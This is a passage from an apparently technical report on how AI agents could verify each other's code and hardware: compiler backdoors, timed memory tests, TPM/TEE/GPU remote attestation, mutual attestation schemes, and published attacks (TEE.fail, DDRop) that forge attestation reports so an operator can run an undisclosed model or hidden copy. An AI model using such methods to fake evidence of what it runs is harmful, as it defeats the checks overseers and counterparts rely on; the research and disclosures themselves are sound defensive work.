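To rule out a second program, B would need to know how much computing power A has. Suppose A's machine can do 100 units of work per second and the agreed program needs 30. B could require A to use the other 70 to solve puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding inputs that produce particular hashes. But if the machine can do 110 units, 10 remain free, and A could free more by finding a faster way to solve the puzzles. A would also be defenceless while its machine was fully occupied. The proposer thought the scheme might suit a brief negotiation, or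 a relationship in which one side is much more powerful.

Inspection is also risky for A, because anyone who can read A's memory can copy its keys and weights. B faces a different risk if it runs A's code to see what A will do, since A might detect the simulation and behave better than usual.

The most general reply compares B's check to airport security. A checkpoint's designers can succeed without being cleverer than every smuggler, as long as they make smuggling difficult enough that travellers prefer to leave the contraband at home. This agrees with the earlier calculation that honesty is the better strategy once B detects a false display more than half the time. Critics objected that an airport knows roughly what travellers can do and can survive a mistake, whereas B may face an agent with unknown abilities and lose everything. The required detection rate does approach certainty as the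 possible loss grows, so the analogy works better for small trades than for mergers.

### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Even if B watches the right source code go onto a new machine, the machine may run the wrong program. A compiler first translates the source code into machine code, which is much harder to read. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), describes how to corrupt this translation without leaving a trace in any source code.

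The trick works because programmers often write a compiler in its own language and build each version with the previous one. Thompson's harmless example is "\v", the code for the vertical tab character. The first time, a programmer has to define "\v" in the compiler's source as character number 11. Once the new compiler is installed, the programmer can change the source to define "\v" as "\v". The number 11 then appears nowhere in the source, but every later compiler inherits it from the one that built it.

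Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. He first added code that detected when the compiler was translating the Unix login program and made login accept an extra password he had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second piece of code that detected when the compiler was translating itself and inserted both pieces into the result. He compiled this version once, installed it and deleted both additions from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source then contained the backdoor. He concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same attack.

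If A's side supplies the compiler for a joint construction, B's review of the source code proves very little. Attackers used a simpler version of this method in 2015, when XcodeGhost, a counterfeit copy of Apple's development software, put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps made by honest developers.

Wheeler, in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a defence from an idea by Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, a supplier provides a compiler's source code and an executable that the supplier says came from compiling that source with itself. The check has three steps:

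1. Compile the source with an unrelated, trusted compiler. The result will differ from the supplier's executable, because different compilers produce different machine code, but it should behave as the source prescribes.
2. Use that result to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the second result with the supplier's executable, bit by bit.

If the supplier's executable is uncorrupted, the same program produced both it and the second result from the same input, so the two should be identical. If the executable contains Thompson's backdoor, the second result lacks it and the two differ. Wheeler formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler that he had deliberately corrupted.

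A match shows that the source accurately represents the executable, but someone still has to read the source. The proof also assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input, and that the trusted compiler, the machines and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect the test. The trusted compiler can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the test. B can also choose it after A has supplied the executable, so A would have to guess which compilers to corrupt. This is a considerable improvement on trusting a single compiler, as long as the alternatives are independent. When developers used the method to check GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building other software, they got identical results on three Linux-family systems. Wheeler cautions that these systems shared many components and used versions of the same compiler,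 so the result added only limited confidence.

In a mailing-list thread named after Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected that the regress continues beyond the compiler. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can be defined to include other components, so that the test covers them too. This moves the stopping point further down but doesn't remove it. Wheeler says that extending the test to hardware is much harder, because chips are harder to compare than files and chip designers are often not legally allowed to know everything their chips contain.

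The method also covers only part of an agent based on a language model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that such models break the reproducible link between source code and the program people run. To rebuild a model, B would need the training data, settings, software tools and hardware configuration as well as the code. B can compile the software around the model twice, but it will usually have to accept the weights as a finished file and check only that the file on the new machine is the one A showed.

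### Testing a machine with a timed calculation

Joint construction begins with a machine that is supposed to be empty, but malware can survive a restart or a reinstallation by hiding in the small processors that control a disk, a network card or a USB port. *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally* (Gligor and Woo, 2019) gives a test that shows, with a calculable probability, that a machine's memory and registers (the small storage slots inside its processors) contain exactly what the tester put there. "Unconditionally" means that the test uses no secret keys or trusted chips and assumes no limit on the attacker's computing power.

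The verifier is a separate trusted device connected to the machine. It asks the machine to fill its memory with content the verifier has chosen. The machine's own start-up software, which may be infected, does this. The verifier then sends random numbers that define a calculation over the entire contents, and it accepts only if the correct answer arrives at the correct time. A hidden program would occupy space meant for the chosen content, so to answer correctly it would have to store the missing content somewhere else or reconstruct it, which takes extra space or time.

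This argument works only if no cleverer program can do the calculation with less. The calculation is therefore a polynomial for which Gligor and Woo could prove exact minimums:

H(v) = Σ (vᵢ ⊕ sᵢ) · xⁱ mod p, summed over i = 0, …, d

sᵢ = Σ rⱼ · (i + 1)ʲ mod p, summed over j = 0, …, k − 1

Here vᵢ is the content of memory word i, and ⊕ combines two numbers bit by bit. The random numbers in the challenge are x and r₀ to rₖ₋₁. p is the largest prime below 2^(w−1), where w is the number of bits in a word, and "mod p" means the remainder after division by p. The verifier chooses k so that the random numbers fill all the general-purpose registers, leaving no room there for anything else.

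Horner's rule, the standard way to evaluate a polynomial, starts with the highest coefficient, then repeatedly multiplies by x and adds the next coefficient. In the paper's model of a computer, where every instruction takes one unit of time, the rule uses k + 22 words of storage and (6k − 4)·6d units of time. By Theorem 5, an adversary can reduce the space, the time or both with probability at most 3/p, even if it rewrites the program after seeing the challenge.

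A computer contains several processors, and an infected network card could help the main processor cheat or reinfect it after its test. The verifier therefore tests all c devices at once and gives the faster ones longer calculations, so that they finish together. By Theorem 7, malware survives one round with probability at most 9c/p. The polynomial doesn't cover every bit of every word, so the verifier then runs an ordinary hash over the full contents. By Theorem 8, one round of the timed test followed by the hash succeeds with probability higher than 1 − 10c/p. With 32-bit words and 16 devices, the chance of failure is below about 1 in 13 million. A second round of the timed test makes malware's chance of survival negligible.

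Execution times typically vary by 0.2% to 2.6%, so earlier timing tests had to allow some slack, which attackers could use. Gligor and Woo remove most of the variation by disabling or clearing the processor's caches, which are small, fast stores of recently used data. On a small ARM board with 512 MB of memory, a calculation covering the whole memory took close to 700 seconds. A slack of 0.2% would have given malware 1.4 seconds, or 1.4 billion cycles of that board's processor.

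These were preliminary measurements on one small board. A server with 512 GB of memory would need about eight days at the same speed, although its processors would be faster and could share the work. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) continues this research for embedded devices, which often work unattended in factories and medical equipment.

Gligor and Woo assume that the verifier has true random numbers and a direct connection to the machine, with so little delay that it would detect the machine forwarding the challenge to a faster computer elsewhere. They suggest attaching the verifier to the machine's main internal data bus. The test therefore can't run over the internet. It also establishes the machine's state only at the moment the chosen program starts. Both agents need to trust the verifier too. It could steal from A because it has direct access to all of A's memory, so A has as much reason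 to examine the verifier as B has to examine A's machine.

### Whether the hardware matches its description

The time and space limits apply to a particular machine, so the verifier needs a correct specification of its chips and device controllers. Gligor and Woo designed the test for an attacker who infects someone else's computer, perhaps with only a few minutes of physical access. Here, A's operator owns the computer and could secretly install a faster processor or extra memory. A hidden program may then have the room it needs and still answer on time.

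*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines how rival states could check each other's AI development, considers this kind of opponent. A hardware designer may state false performance figures, so an inspector must check that the chips match the claimed design and, separately, that the design has no backdoor. One method is to strip and scan a random sample of chips layer by layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers.

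The inspection destroys the chips it tests, so it gives evidence about a batch rather than about the chip that will run the agent. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, an inspector would need to sample about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If A's operator altered a chip after the inspection, the inspection would not have caught it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. They considered attacks such as replacing the silicon inside a chip's package and changing the chemical doping of individual transistors. A software update can't repair either one once the chip is in use.

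The same paper proposes a way to avoid needing a processor both sides trust. A gateway on the data centre's network connection cleans up the traffic and records hashes of it. Passive optical splitters, which only divide a beam of light, let the parties observe what the untrusted parts of the gateway are doing. The parties still have to trust some hardware, but it is simpler. B learns what enters and leaves A's machines, but not which program produced the output. An inspector could re-run some of the work to find out, but would need a data centre both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds it unclear what would give the two sides enough confidence in such a data centre, and building one might take years of collaboration.

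### Undisclosed copies

All these methods require B, or a device B trusts, to be physically next to A's machine, with correct tools and a correct description of the hardware. That may be affordable for states or for two AIs planning a merger. It is not feasible for agents trading 30 cents at a time on rented servers, which need something they can check from a distance, such as signed reports from chips. With enough money and effort, B can improve its access and instruments, but it has much less control over what exists elsewhere.

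Because A's files can be copied, its operator could let B watch the new machine being built, shut down the old one in front of B, and start a stored copy elsewhere the next day. To rule this out, B would have to track every copy, including any that are offline and set to start on a particular date. The timed test doesn't help, because the tested machine is in the same state whether or not another copy exists.

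How much harm a copy can do depends on what it controls. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, B only needs A's move to come from the machine B has checked, so a copy that can't send that move is harmless. To protect A's money, the new machine can create a fresh account key during construction, and A can then move the money to the new account, which makes the old key useless. If A instead handed its old key to the new machine, any stored copy would still have that key and could use it.

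The harder case is a copy with resources that A never declared. Suppose A and B build a joint machine to bid for both of them at an auction, so that they stop bidding against each other. A hidden copy of A, with its own server and bank account, can still enter the auction under another name. A's operator would then be breaking the agreement even if the joint machine worked exactly as designed. To prevent this, B would need a complete inventory of what A's operator owns, which B can't get by inspecting A's machine.

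## Hardware attestation between two agents, each checking the other

Many processors can now sign a statement about the software they have loaded, and B can check it remotely. This statement is called an attestation report, or quote, and the procedure is called remote attestation. The report is evidence for an execution claim, a claim that a particular program is running on A's machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) points out that without such evidence, A's operator could change the program before loading it, or run a different program that imitates it, and B would have no way to notice.

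### One attestation, step by step

Suppose A runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a running program from the machine's operator. The program inside is called an enclave. B has already read A's program, concluded that it cooperates, and worked out the measurement it expects to see, called the reference value. The check has six steps.

1. The processor loads A's program into isolated memory and hashes it. In Intel's SGX, as Chen and Zhang (2020) explain in *MAGE*, the processor adds 256 bytes to the hash at a time and fixes the result before the program can start.
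2. B sends a new random number.
3. A's program creates a pair of keys for this conversation. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, B's random number and a hash of the new public key.
4. B checks the signature and follows the certificates from the signing key up to the manufacturer's public key, which B already has. It also asks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them.
5. B compares the measurement in the report with the reference value.
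6. If everything matches, B uses the public key from the report to set up an encrypted connection.

The last step guards against evidence about the wrong machine. An attacker can still forward B's messages to another computer, but only the enclave described in the report has the private key, so B is talking to the program it checked as long as the hardware works.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for this procedure, called RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), from the IETF, which develops internet standards. A's machine is the Attester, which produces evidence about itself. B is both the Verifier, which appraises that evidence, and the Relying Party, which decides what to do with the result, though B could hand the verification to a separate service. The chip maker is the Endorser, which vouches for the hardware, and a Reference Value Provider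 supplies the expected measurements. A Verifier Owner sets the rules for appraising evidence, and a Relying Party Owner sets the rules for acting on the result. B's operator would normally be both.

Birkholz and colleagues use "roots of trust" mostly for components that an Endorser must vouch for because nothing produces evidence about them. In the six steps, that means the part of the chip that hashes and signs. They also point out that the random number shows only that the hardware signed the report recently. The measurement inside may date from when the program started, which could be months ago.

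### What a TPM records and what a TEE protects

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the kind of security chip in the earlier example of hashes and signatures, can also sign a measurement. It doesn't measure anything itself. Another component, such as the start-up code or the operating system, hashes each file and passes the result to the TPM, which updates a register:

new register value = H(old register value ‖ new hash)

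Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Software that loads later can add to the register but can't remove an earlier entry. When B asks, the TPM signs the register values together with B's random number.

The program then runs in ordinary memory. A's operator controls the operating system and could alter the program after the TPM has recorded its hash. The next quote would still show the original hash. The operator could also copy the private key for the encrypted connection out of memory. A TEE prevents both by encrypting the program's memory with keys that the operating system never has, so it is much more suitable when B distrusts A's operator.

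The makers of most commercial TEEs don't claim that they can withstand hardware tampering, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory. An operator who owns the machine has the time and access to try this. An ordinary attestation report doesn't help B judge the risk, because it shows which code is running but not where. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose tying the TEE's evidence to evidence from a TPM in the same machine. B can then tell that the enclave is running in a known data centre, whose owner B trusts to keep attackers away from the hardware.

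### Adding the GPU and the model

A large language model runs mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so a report from the main processor covers only part of the machine. NVIDIA has offered a confidential mode on its GPUs since the H100 generation, but the mode works only with a TEE on the main processor. *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential software on clusters, calls that TEE the trust anchor of the combined system.

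*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how the GPU's attestation works from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, because NVIDIA publishes few details. NVIDIA burns a secret device key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a secret stored in its fuses and measurements of its firmware, and uses the device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key. A verifier inside the main processor's TEE then checks a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. The GPU signs a report containing 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with reference values downloaded from NVIDIA.

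NVIDIA is therefore both Endorser and Reference Value Provider. It also wrote the firmware, most of which outsiders can't read, so a match with the reference values shows that the GPU is running what NVIDIA published but gives little evidence that the firmware is sound. On an H100, Gu and colleagues found that some of the data controlling commands between the two processors was unencrypted. An attacker who controlled the host could alter that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which could partly undermine the claim that the program ran correctly. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA.

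The two reports must also describe the same machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts the GPU's report into a field of the Intel report reserved for user data, so one signature covers both.

In confidential mode, the H100 encrypted neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs, but NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that confidential mode on that generation reduced language model throughput by about 1–3% when well configured and 30–40% when poorly configured. They assumed the mode was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

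Even a combined report may leave out most of A's decision procedure. The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration, and the main processor's cover what it loaded at launch. Weights, prompts and tools are often loaded later. A simple remedy for the weights is to put their hash in the measured code and have that code load only weights that match it.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a more thorough system, Omega. The hardware measures a small monitor program at launch. For each request, the system measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these measurements with those of the model, the data and the agent's policy in one report. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, considers Omega one of the more complete designs so far. Because the report includes the result, B can check that the move it received is the one the program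 produced, so an operator could not replace "cooperate" with "defect" without B detecting it.

The whole chain involves a fair number of parties, and B depends on each of them for something different.

| Party | What B takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Whoever reads A's program | That they judged its behaviour correctly |
| Developers of the compiler and build tools | That the executable matches the source |
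| Maker of the main processor | That the chip isolates the program, hashes the right bytes and keeps its key secret |
| Maker of the GPU | The same for the GPU, and that its closed firmware is sound |
| The makers' certificate services | That they certify only genuine chips and revoke compromised ones promptly |
| Supplier of reference values | That the expected measurement belongs to the program B wants |
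| Whoever controls the building | That nobody tampers with the hardware |

One company can fill several rows. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a TEE called Nitro Enclaves, and AWS explains that the hypervisor isolating the enclaves also signs their reports. B then relies on the cloud operator. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) adds that the standard tools put a precompiled operating-system kernel and driver into each enclave. AWS names the public code that generated these files, but Trail of Bits could not verify that they came from it. The files' hash would match every time, whatever they contain.

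### Attestation in both directions

In a handshake, A also has to check B, so the agents run the procedure once in each direction. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for networks of agents, allows three arrangements. Two agents on the same host can use that host's trusted software, a separate attestation service can coordinate the exchange, or the agents can check each other directly. Using the shared host's software is convenient but gives B little protection if A's operator controls the host, because the same software attests to both agents.

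One agent usually has to show its evidence before it has checked the other. Birkholz and colleagues note that the evidence must then be safe to show to a stranger. This matters because a report can reveal that a machine runs old software with known weaknesses.

The exchange itself is simple enough to prove correct. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof for a small example of mutual attestation on a mathematical model of a processor. The proof covers enclaves on one machine and assumes that the hardware and firmware behave as specified.

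The remaining difficulty is where each agent gets the reference value it checks the other against. If only A checks B, A's developer waits until B is finished, hashes B and writes the hash into A. If each program has to contain the other's hash, neither developer can finish first.

A toy hash shows why. It treats a program as a list of numbers and starts from 0. For each number, it multiplies the running total by 7, adds the number and keeps the last two digits. A's own code is the list 4, 9, which gives 4 and then 7 × 4 + 9 = 37. B's own code is 6, 2, which gives 6 and then 7 × 6 + 2 = 44. Each developer now adds the other agent's hash to the end of their own agent's list. They start by putting 00 in A's list as a placeholder for B's hash.

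| Round | B's hash, as written in A | A's hash after this edit | B's hash once it contains A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 59 | 67 |
| 2 | 67 | 26 | 34 |
| 3 | 34 | 93 | 01 |
| 4 | 01 | 60 | 68 |

In round 1, A's hash is the last two digits of 7 × 37 + 0 = 259. Writing 59 into B gives 7 × 44 + 59 = 367, so B's hash is 67, but A still contains 00. Correcting A changes A's hash, which makes the number in B wrong. Every round adds 67 to B's hash, so the number in A is always out of date. No starting number would work, because B's hash would have to equal itself plus 67. With a real 256-bit hash, a matching pair might exist, but finding it would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

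The problem disappears if both agents run the same program. Each can read its own measurement from a hardware report and require the other's to match. This is CliqueBot with hardware evidence in place of the game's guarantee about source code. Two agents with different owners, prompts and tools would have to combine everything into one program and select their roles with a setting, which the report must also cover.

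### A third party that supplies the hashes

Developers can also keep the hashes out of the programs. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* proposes a notary service that stores the measurements of approved programs. For example, a measurement might be added to the list once three of five authorised signers approve it. When A and B meet, each queries the notary for the measurements to accept. Each program contains a way to recognise the notary instead of the other program's hash, so developers can change B without editing A.

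The signers can approve any program, including one that defects. Rival owners would have to agree on who the signers are, and anyone who corrupted enough of them could get everyone to accept an impostor.

The agents could check the developer's signature instead of the hash, and SGX reports include the developer's identity for this purpose. Chen and Zhang object that an attacker could then start an outdated version with a known flaw, take it over and use it to gain the other enclave's trust.

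### MAGE: deriving the other's hash from shared data

Chen and Zhang's own solution, MAGE, uses the fact that a hash function processes a program from beginning to end. Anyone who has the intermediate result at some point, and the rest of the program, can finish the calculation.

In the toy example, the running totals after each agent's own code are 37 for A and 44 for B. The developers exchange these totals and add the same two numbers, 37 and 44, to the end of both programs. A becomes 4, 9, 37, 44 and B becomes 6, 2, 37, 44. To find B's hash, A reads 44 from its own copy of the shared data and continues from there:

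- 7 × 44 + 37 = 345, so the running total is 45.
- 7 × 45 + 44 = 359, so B's hash is 59.

The hardware gets 59 too when it hashes B's whole list. B finds A's hash, which is 16, by starting from 37. Nothing changes when the developers add the shared data, because the totals cover only the code before it. For a group of programs, let Cⱼ be the code of program j and S the shared data, which contains H(Cⱼ) for every member. Then:

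H(Cⱼ ‖ S) = H(H(Cⱼ) ‖ S)

The right-hand side means continuing the calculation from the running total H(Cⱼ). In practice, the shared data also records, for each program, the number of bytes already hashed, the location of its shared section in memory, and that section's access permissions.

In Chen and Zhang's SGX prototype, supporting mutual attestation among up to 85 enclaves added 62 KB of memory to each enclave, and deriving one measurement took about 21.7 microseconds. The processor has to load the shared section last, so they adapted Intel's development tools and the enclave loader. They expect the method to work on other TEEs that compute measurements similarly.

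MAGE lets developers keep their source code secret from each other. A knows B's hash, but can't tell from its own data which program the hash stands for. Someone still has to read B's code and confirm that its running total matches the one in the shared data.

### Imamura: reconstructing the other's source

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, August 2026) presents a different solution, in which each program can reproduce the other's complete source code and compute the hash from it.

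It may seem that A would have to contain B's text, which contains A's text, and so on without end. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, avoids this. In Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string `s` holds the program's text with a gap (`%r`) where the string itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with `s` and prints the result, which is the program. The string never has to contain itself, because the program uses it twice, once as a template and once as the text to insert.

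Imamura applies the same trick to a group of programs. A and B both contain a record with the main part of each program and some shared code:

```
source(name) = shared code + name + record + main part of name

main part of A:
    expected = hash(source("B"))
    if attested_hash(peer) == expected: COOPERATE
    else: DEFECT
```

B's main part is the same as A's, with "A" in place of "B". The record doesn't contain either hash or a second copy of itself. When A calls `source("B")`, the function assembles B's text and inserts the record where it appears in B's file, so the result matches the file exactly.

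The general statement is a system of equations, one for each of the k programs:

φ_{eᵢ} = fᵢ(e₁, …, eₖ, −), for i = 1, …, k

Here eᵢ is the source code of program i, and φ_{eᵢ} is what that code computes. The designer wants program i to behave as fᵢ, and that behaviour may depend on the source code of every program in the group. The dash stands for the input that arrives at run time. For two agents, the equations are φ_{e_A} = f_A(e_A, e_B, −) and φ_{e_B} = f_B(e_A, e_B, −). These are fixed-point equations because the unknown source codes appear on both sides.

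Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the equation for a single program always has a solution, as long as a computer can calculate f. Raymond Smullyan later stated the version for several programs. Both proofs also show how to find the solution, and Imamura turned these methods into tools that generate the programs.

The toy example had no solution because it required A's text to contain B's hash. Kleene's equation only requires A to behave as if it had B's source, and A can do that by computing that source when it runs.

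#### The two prototypes

The first prototype is a pair of Python scripts with TPMs. Each script reconstructs the other's file and hashes it with SHA-256. The two then exchange keys and signed quotes that cover the random numbers and the session's keys. Each accepts the other only if the register value in the other's quote matches the one it calculated.

This experiment tests the calculation of reference values but provides no real hardware evidence. By default, the TPMs were software emulators, and each script accepted the other's signing key without checking its origin. Each script also measured itself, so a dishonest one could have reported any hash. Imamura notes that a real deployment should leave the measuring to a trusted component, such as the part of the Linux kernel that hashes files as it loads them.

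The second prototype uses Nitro Enclaves. The hardware there measures a finished image instead of source code, so each enclave has to reconstruct the other's source, build the image from it and then compute the measurement. For comparison, Imamura also made a version that only reconstructs and hashes the source. Over ten runs for each enclave, the average times were:

| | Reconstruct and hash | Reconstruct, rebuild and measure |
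|---|---|---|
| Enclave 1 | 0.069 s | 6.853 s |
| Enclave 2 | 0.064 s | 6.839 s |

Rebuilding therefore took about 100 times as long as hashing. Seven seconds is acceptable for a relationship that lasts days, but slow for two agents that meet once to trade 30 cents. These enclaves did nothing except rebuild each other, and larger programs would take longer. The prototype also stopped after the enclaves derived the measurements and did not have them exchange signed reports.

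#### Getting the same file from the same source

The second prototype works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces an identical file. Ordinary builds often insert the current time, download the newest version of a library, or combine files in a varying order, each of which changes the file's hash. AWS's usual tools for building enclaves have this problem, so Imamura used Nix, a build system that can lock every input to a specific hash, together with a tool from the bank Monzo.

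A reproducible build does not show that the build tools have not been compromised. If A and B use the same compiler and it contains a Thompson-style backdoor, both builds will contain the backdoor and their hashes will match. Wheeler's comparison with an unrelated compiler would still help, but the developers would have to do it before agreeing on the tools.

The enclaves could avoid rebuilding if someone did it in advance. In an attestable build, a TEE builds the program and signs a certificate linking the source to the resulting measurement. A then reconstructs B's source and checks that the certificate refers to it. Anyone can deliver the certificate, because A would reject a false one. But A must now also trust the maker of the TEE that built the program. If that machine uses an AMD processor and B runs on Nitro, A has to trust AMD as well as AWS.

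Neither prototype contained a language model. Adding one would probably complicate the construction itself very little, because a model's weights don't contain either agent's hash. The developers can hash the weights first and write the result into the source code, so only the code around the model has to refer to the other agent.

### Self-reference in attestation and in program games

CliqueBot compares its opponent's code with its own, so it needs a copy of its own source. The rules of the game can provide one, and outside the game, Kleene's theorem guarantees that a programmer can write a program that produces its own source, called a quine. The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a similar construction, a sentence ψ that refers to its own provability much as a quine refers to its own text.

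Each agent in Imamura's pair resembles a CliqueBot that accepts one particular other program instead of a copy of itself. It is just as strict about the text, so if A's operator adds a space to A without regenerating B, B will reject A. Any change to either agent means regenerating and redeploying both, which is a nuisance for owners who adjust their prompts every week. For larger groups, Imamura shows how to limit this work to the changed program and those that refer to it, directly or indirectly.

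The arrangement has an advantage over a notary because each program can examine the other's source code and confirm that the other is checking it in return. An outside auditor who has one program can reconstruct the whole group. However, every owner has to reveal their source code to the others, a requirement MAGE avoids.

MAGE and Imamura's method both require the developers to work together before the agents run, so they don't help two strangers. Strangers could avoid the circle another way if each can judge unfamiliar code. When they meet, A sends its source, and B builds it, computes the measurement and compares it with A's attestation report. B then decides whether that program will cooperate. Neither program needs to contain anything about the other in advance. A's move may still depend on B's and B's on A's, but FairBot resolves that circle with a proof, as long as the programs are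 simple enough to analyse.

### What still depends on the chip makers

In Imamura's method, each agent works out the reference value itself, so the agents don't need a separate Reference Value Provider, but they still need the Endorser. Imamura says the construction neither strengthens nor weakens the guarantees of the underlying hardware. If A's operator can extract a signing key from a genuine chip, as researchers did in 2025, the operator can sign a report containing the hash B calculated. MAGE and the notary also depend on the signing key staying secret.

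If agent A runs on an Intel processor and agent B on an AMD one, B has to trust Intel and A has to trust AMD. A's operator chooses A's processor, but B bears most of the risk if that processor is flawed. B can limit this risk by accepting only certain processors, but it will then turn away honest agents that use others.

A longer list of accepted attestation products is more convenient but less safe, because an impostor needs to defeat only one of them. Suppose each maker's attestation has an independent 2% chance of being broken. If B accepts five makers instead of one, the chance that at least one is broken rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

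Different hardware also makes reference values harder to calculate. MAGE needs a separate version for each way of computing measurements. Imamura's reconstruction of the source stays the same, but the program must still know how to turn that source into a measurement for the other agent's hardware. B could instead leave all this to a verification service that can process every format and return results in a common one. Birkholz and colleagues point out that B would then need a trust relationship with only one party, although that party would have to trust all the chip makers on B's behalf.

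## Forged attestation reports, 2025 to 2026

B can know the right reference value and still accept a false report. Between October 2025 and November 2026, academic researchers demonstrated several ways to make a false report pass the normal checks, or to present a true report about one machine as evidence about another.

### A signing key from a fully updated machine

The first attack, TEE.fail, became public in October 2025. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an interposer, a circuit placed between a server's processor and its memory that records the traffic between them. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and say a computer hobbyist could build it. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and an agent's operator who owns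 the server has both.

The processor encrypts protected data before sending it to memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that current server chips from Intel and AMD always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address. Someone who records the memory traffic can't read the encrypted values but can see which ones repeat, and if they learn what one value stands for, they can recognise it every time. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to recover secret keys without breaking the encryption. Their attack disproved the assumption that encrypted memory hides what a program is doing from someone who can watch it for long enough.

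The most damaging key the team extracted belonged to an Intel-signed enclave that vouches for a machine's other signing keys. Intel's SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, both depend on this enclave. The team extracted its key from machines that Intel's checking service rated "UpToDate", the highest status. They could then approve their own signing keys and sign any report on any computer, without a TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says that the attack takes about 15 minutes and that the team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, which still verified as UpToDate.

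With such a key, A's operator can write B's reference value into the report, along with B's random number and a connection key the operator controls. The certificates lead back to Intel, so the report passes every check B makes.

The forgery also extended to graphics processors. Without breaking NVIDIA's keys, the team presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no TEE protection. Some systems tie the two processors together by placing the GPU's report inside the main processor's, but anyone who can forge the main processor's signature can forge that link too. A's operator could show B valid evidence for a cooperative model on a protected GPU and run a different model somewhere else.

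An attacker doesn't always need to forge a report. Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts' data confidential, gave all the computers that validate its transactions the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the reporting system. They also took signing keys from software running in a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. If the operator stole the key that secures A's connection to B, it could take over the conversation even after a genuine report.

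Neither chip maker offered a fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position, according to the forum post. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel also said no microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) could change how its current chips encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues expect this type of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

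### Genuine signatures on false measurements

In September 2026, researchers from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google disclosed DDRop, an attack that got Intel's own trusted firmware to sign a false measurement (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026). Guarding the signing key better would not have stopped it. The attack uses an interposer that costs $159 in parts when built in batches of ten, not counting labour and development. Installing it takes one brief visit to the server, and an attacker who controls the host's software can then do everything else remotely.

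DDRop makes selected writes to memory disappear. The old value stays in place and decrypts correctly, so the processor doesn't detect that the update failed. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, whose owner can't tell that the latest line is missing. The memory lacks a guarantee of freshness, which means that it holds the most recent value written to it. Intel and AMD left this guarantee out of their server designs so they could protect the large memories that cloud workloads need.

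On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to gain control over memory that only the trusted firmware should manage. They then started their own virtual machine and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. When the machine requested a report, the firmware produced a valid one containing the false measurement. This worked in both of TDX's memory-protection modes. In the default mode, they could also switch someone else's virtual machine into debug mode and read its contents. DDRop interferes with memory on SGX and SEV-SNP too, but the researchers demonstrated forged reports only on TDX.

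TEE.fail's interposer only observed memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down to suit old laboratory equipment. DDRop runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The DDRop researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had already said, in response to TEE.fail, that physical attacks of this kind were out of scope.

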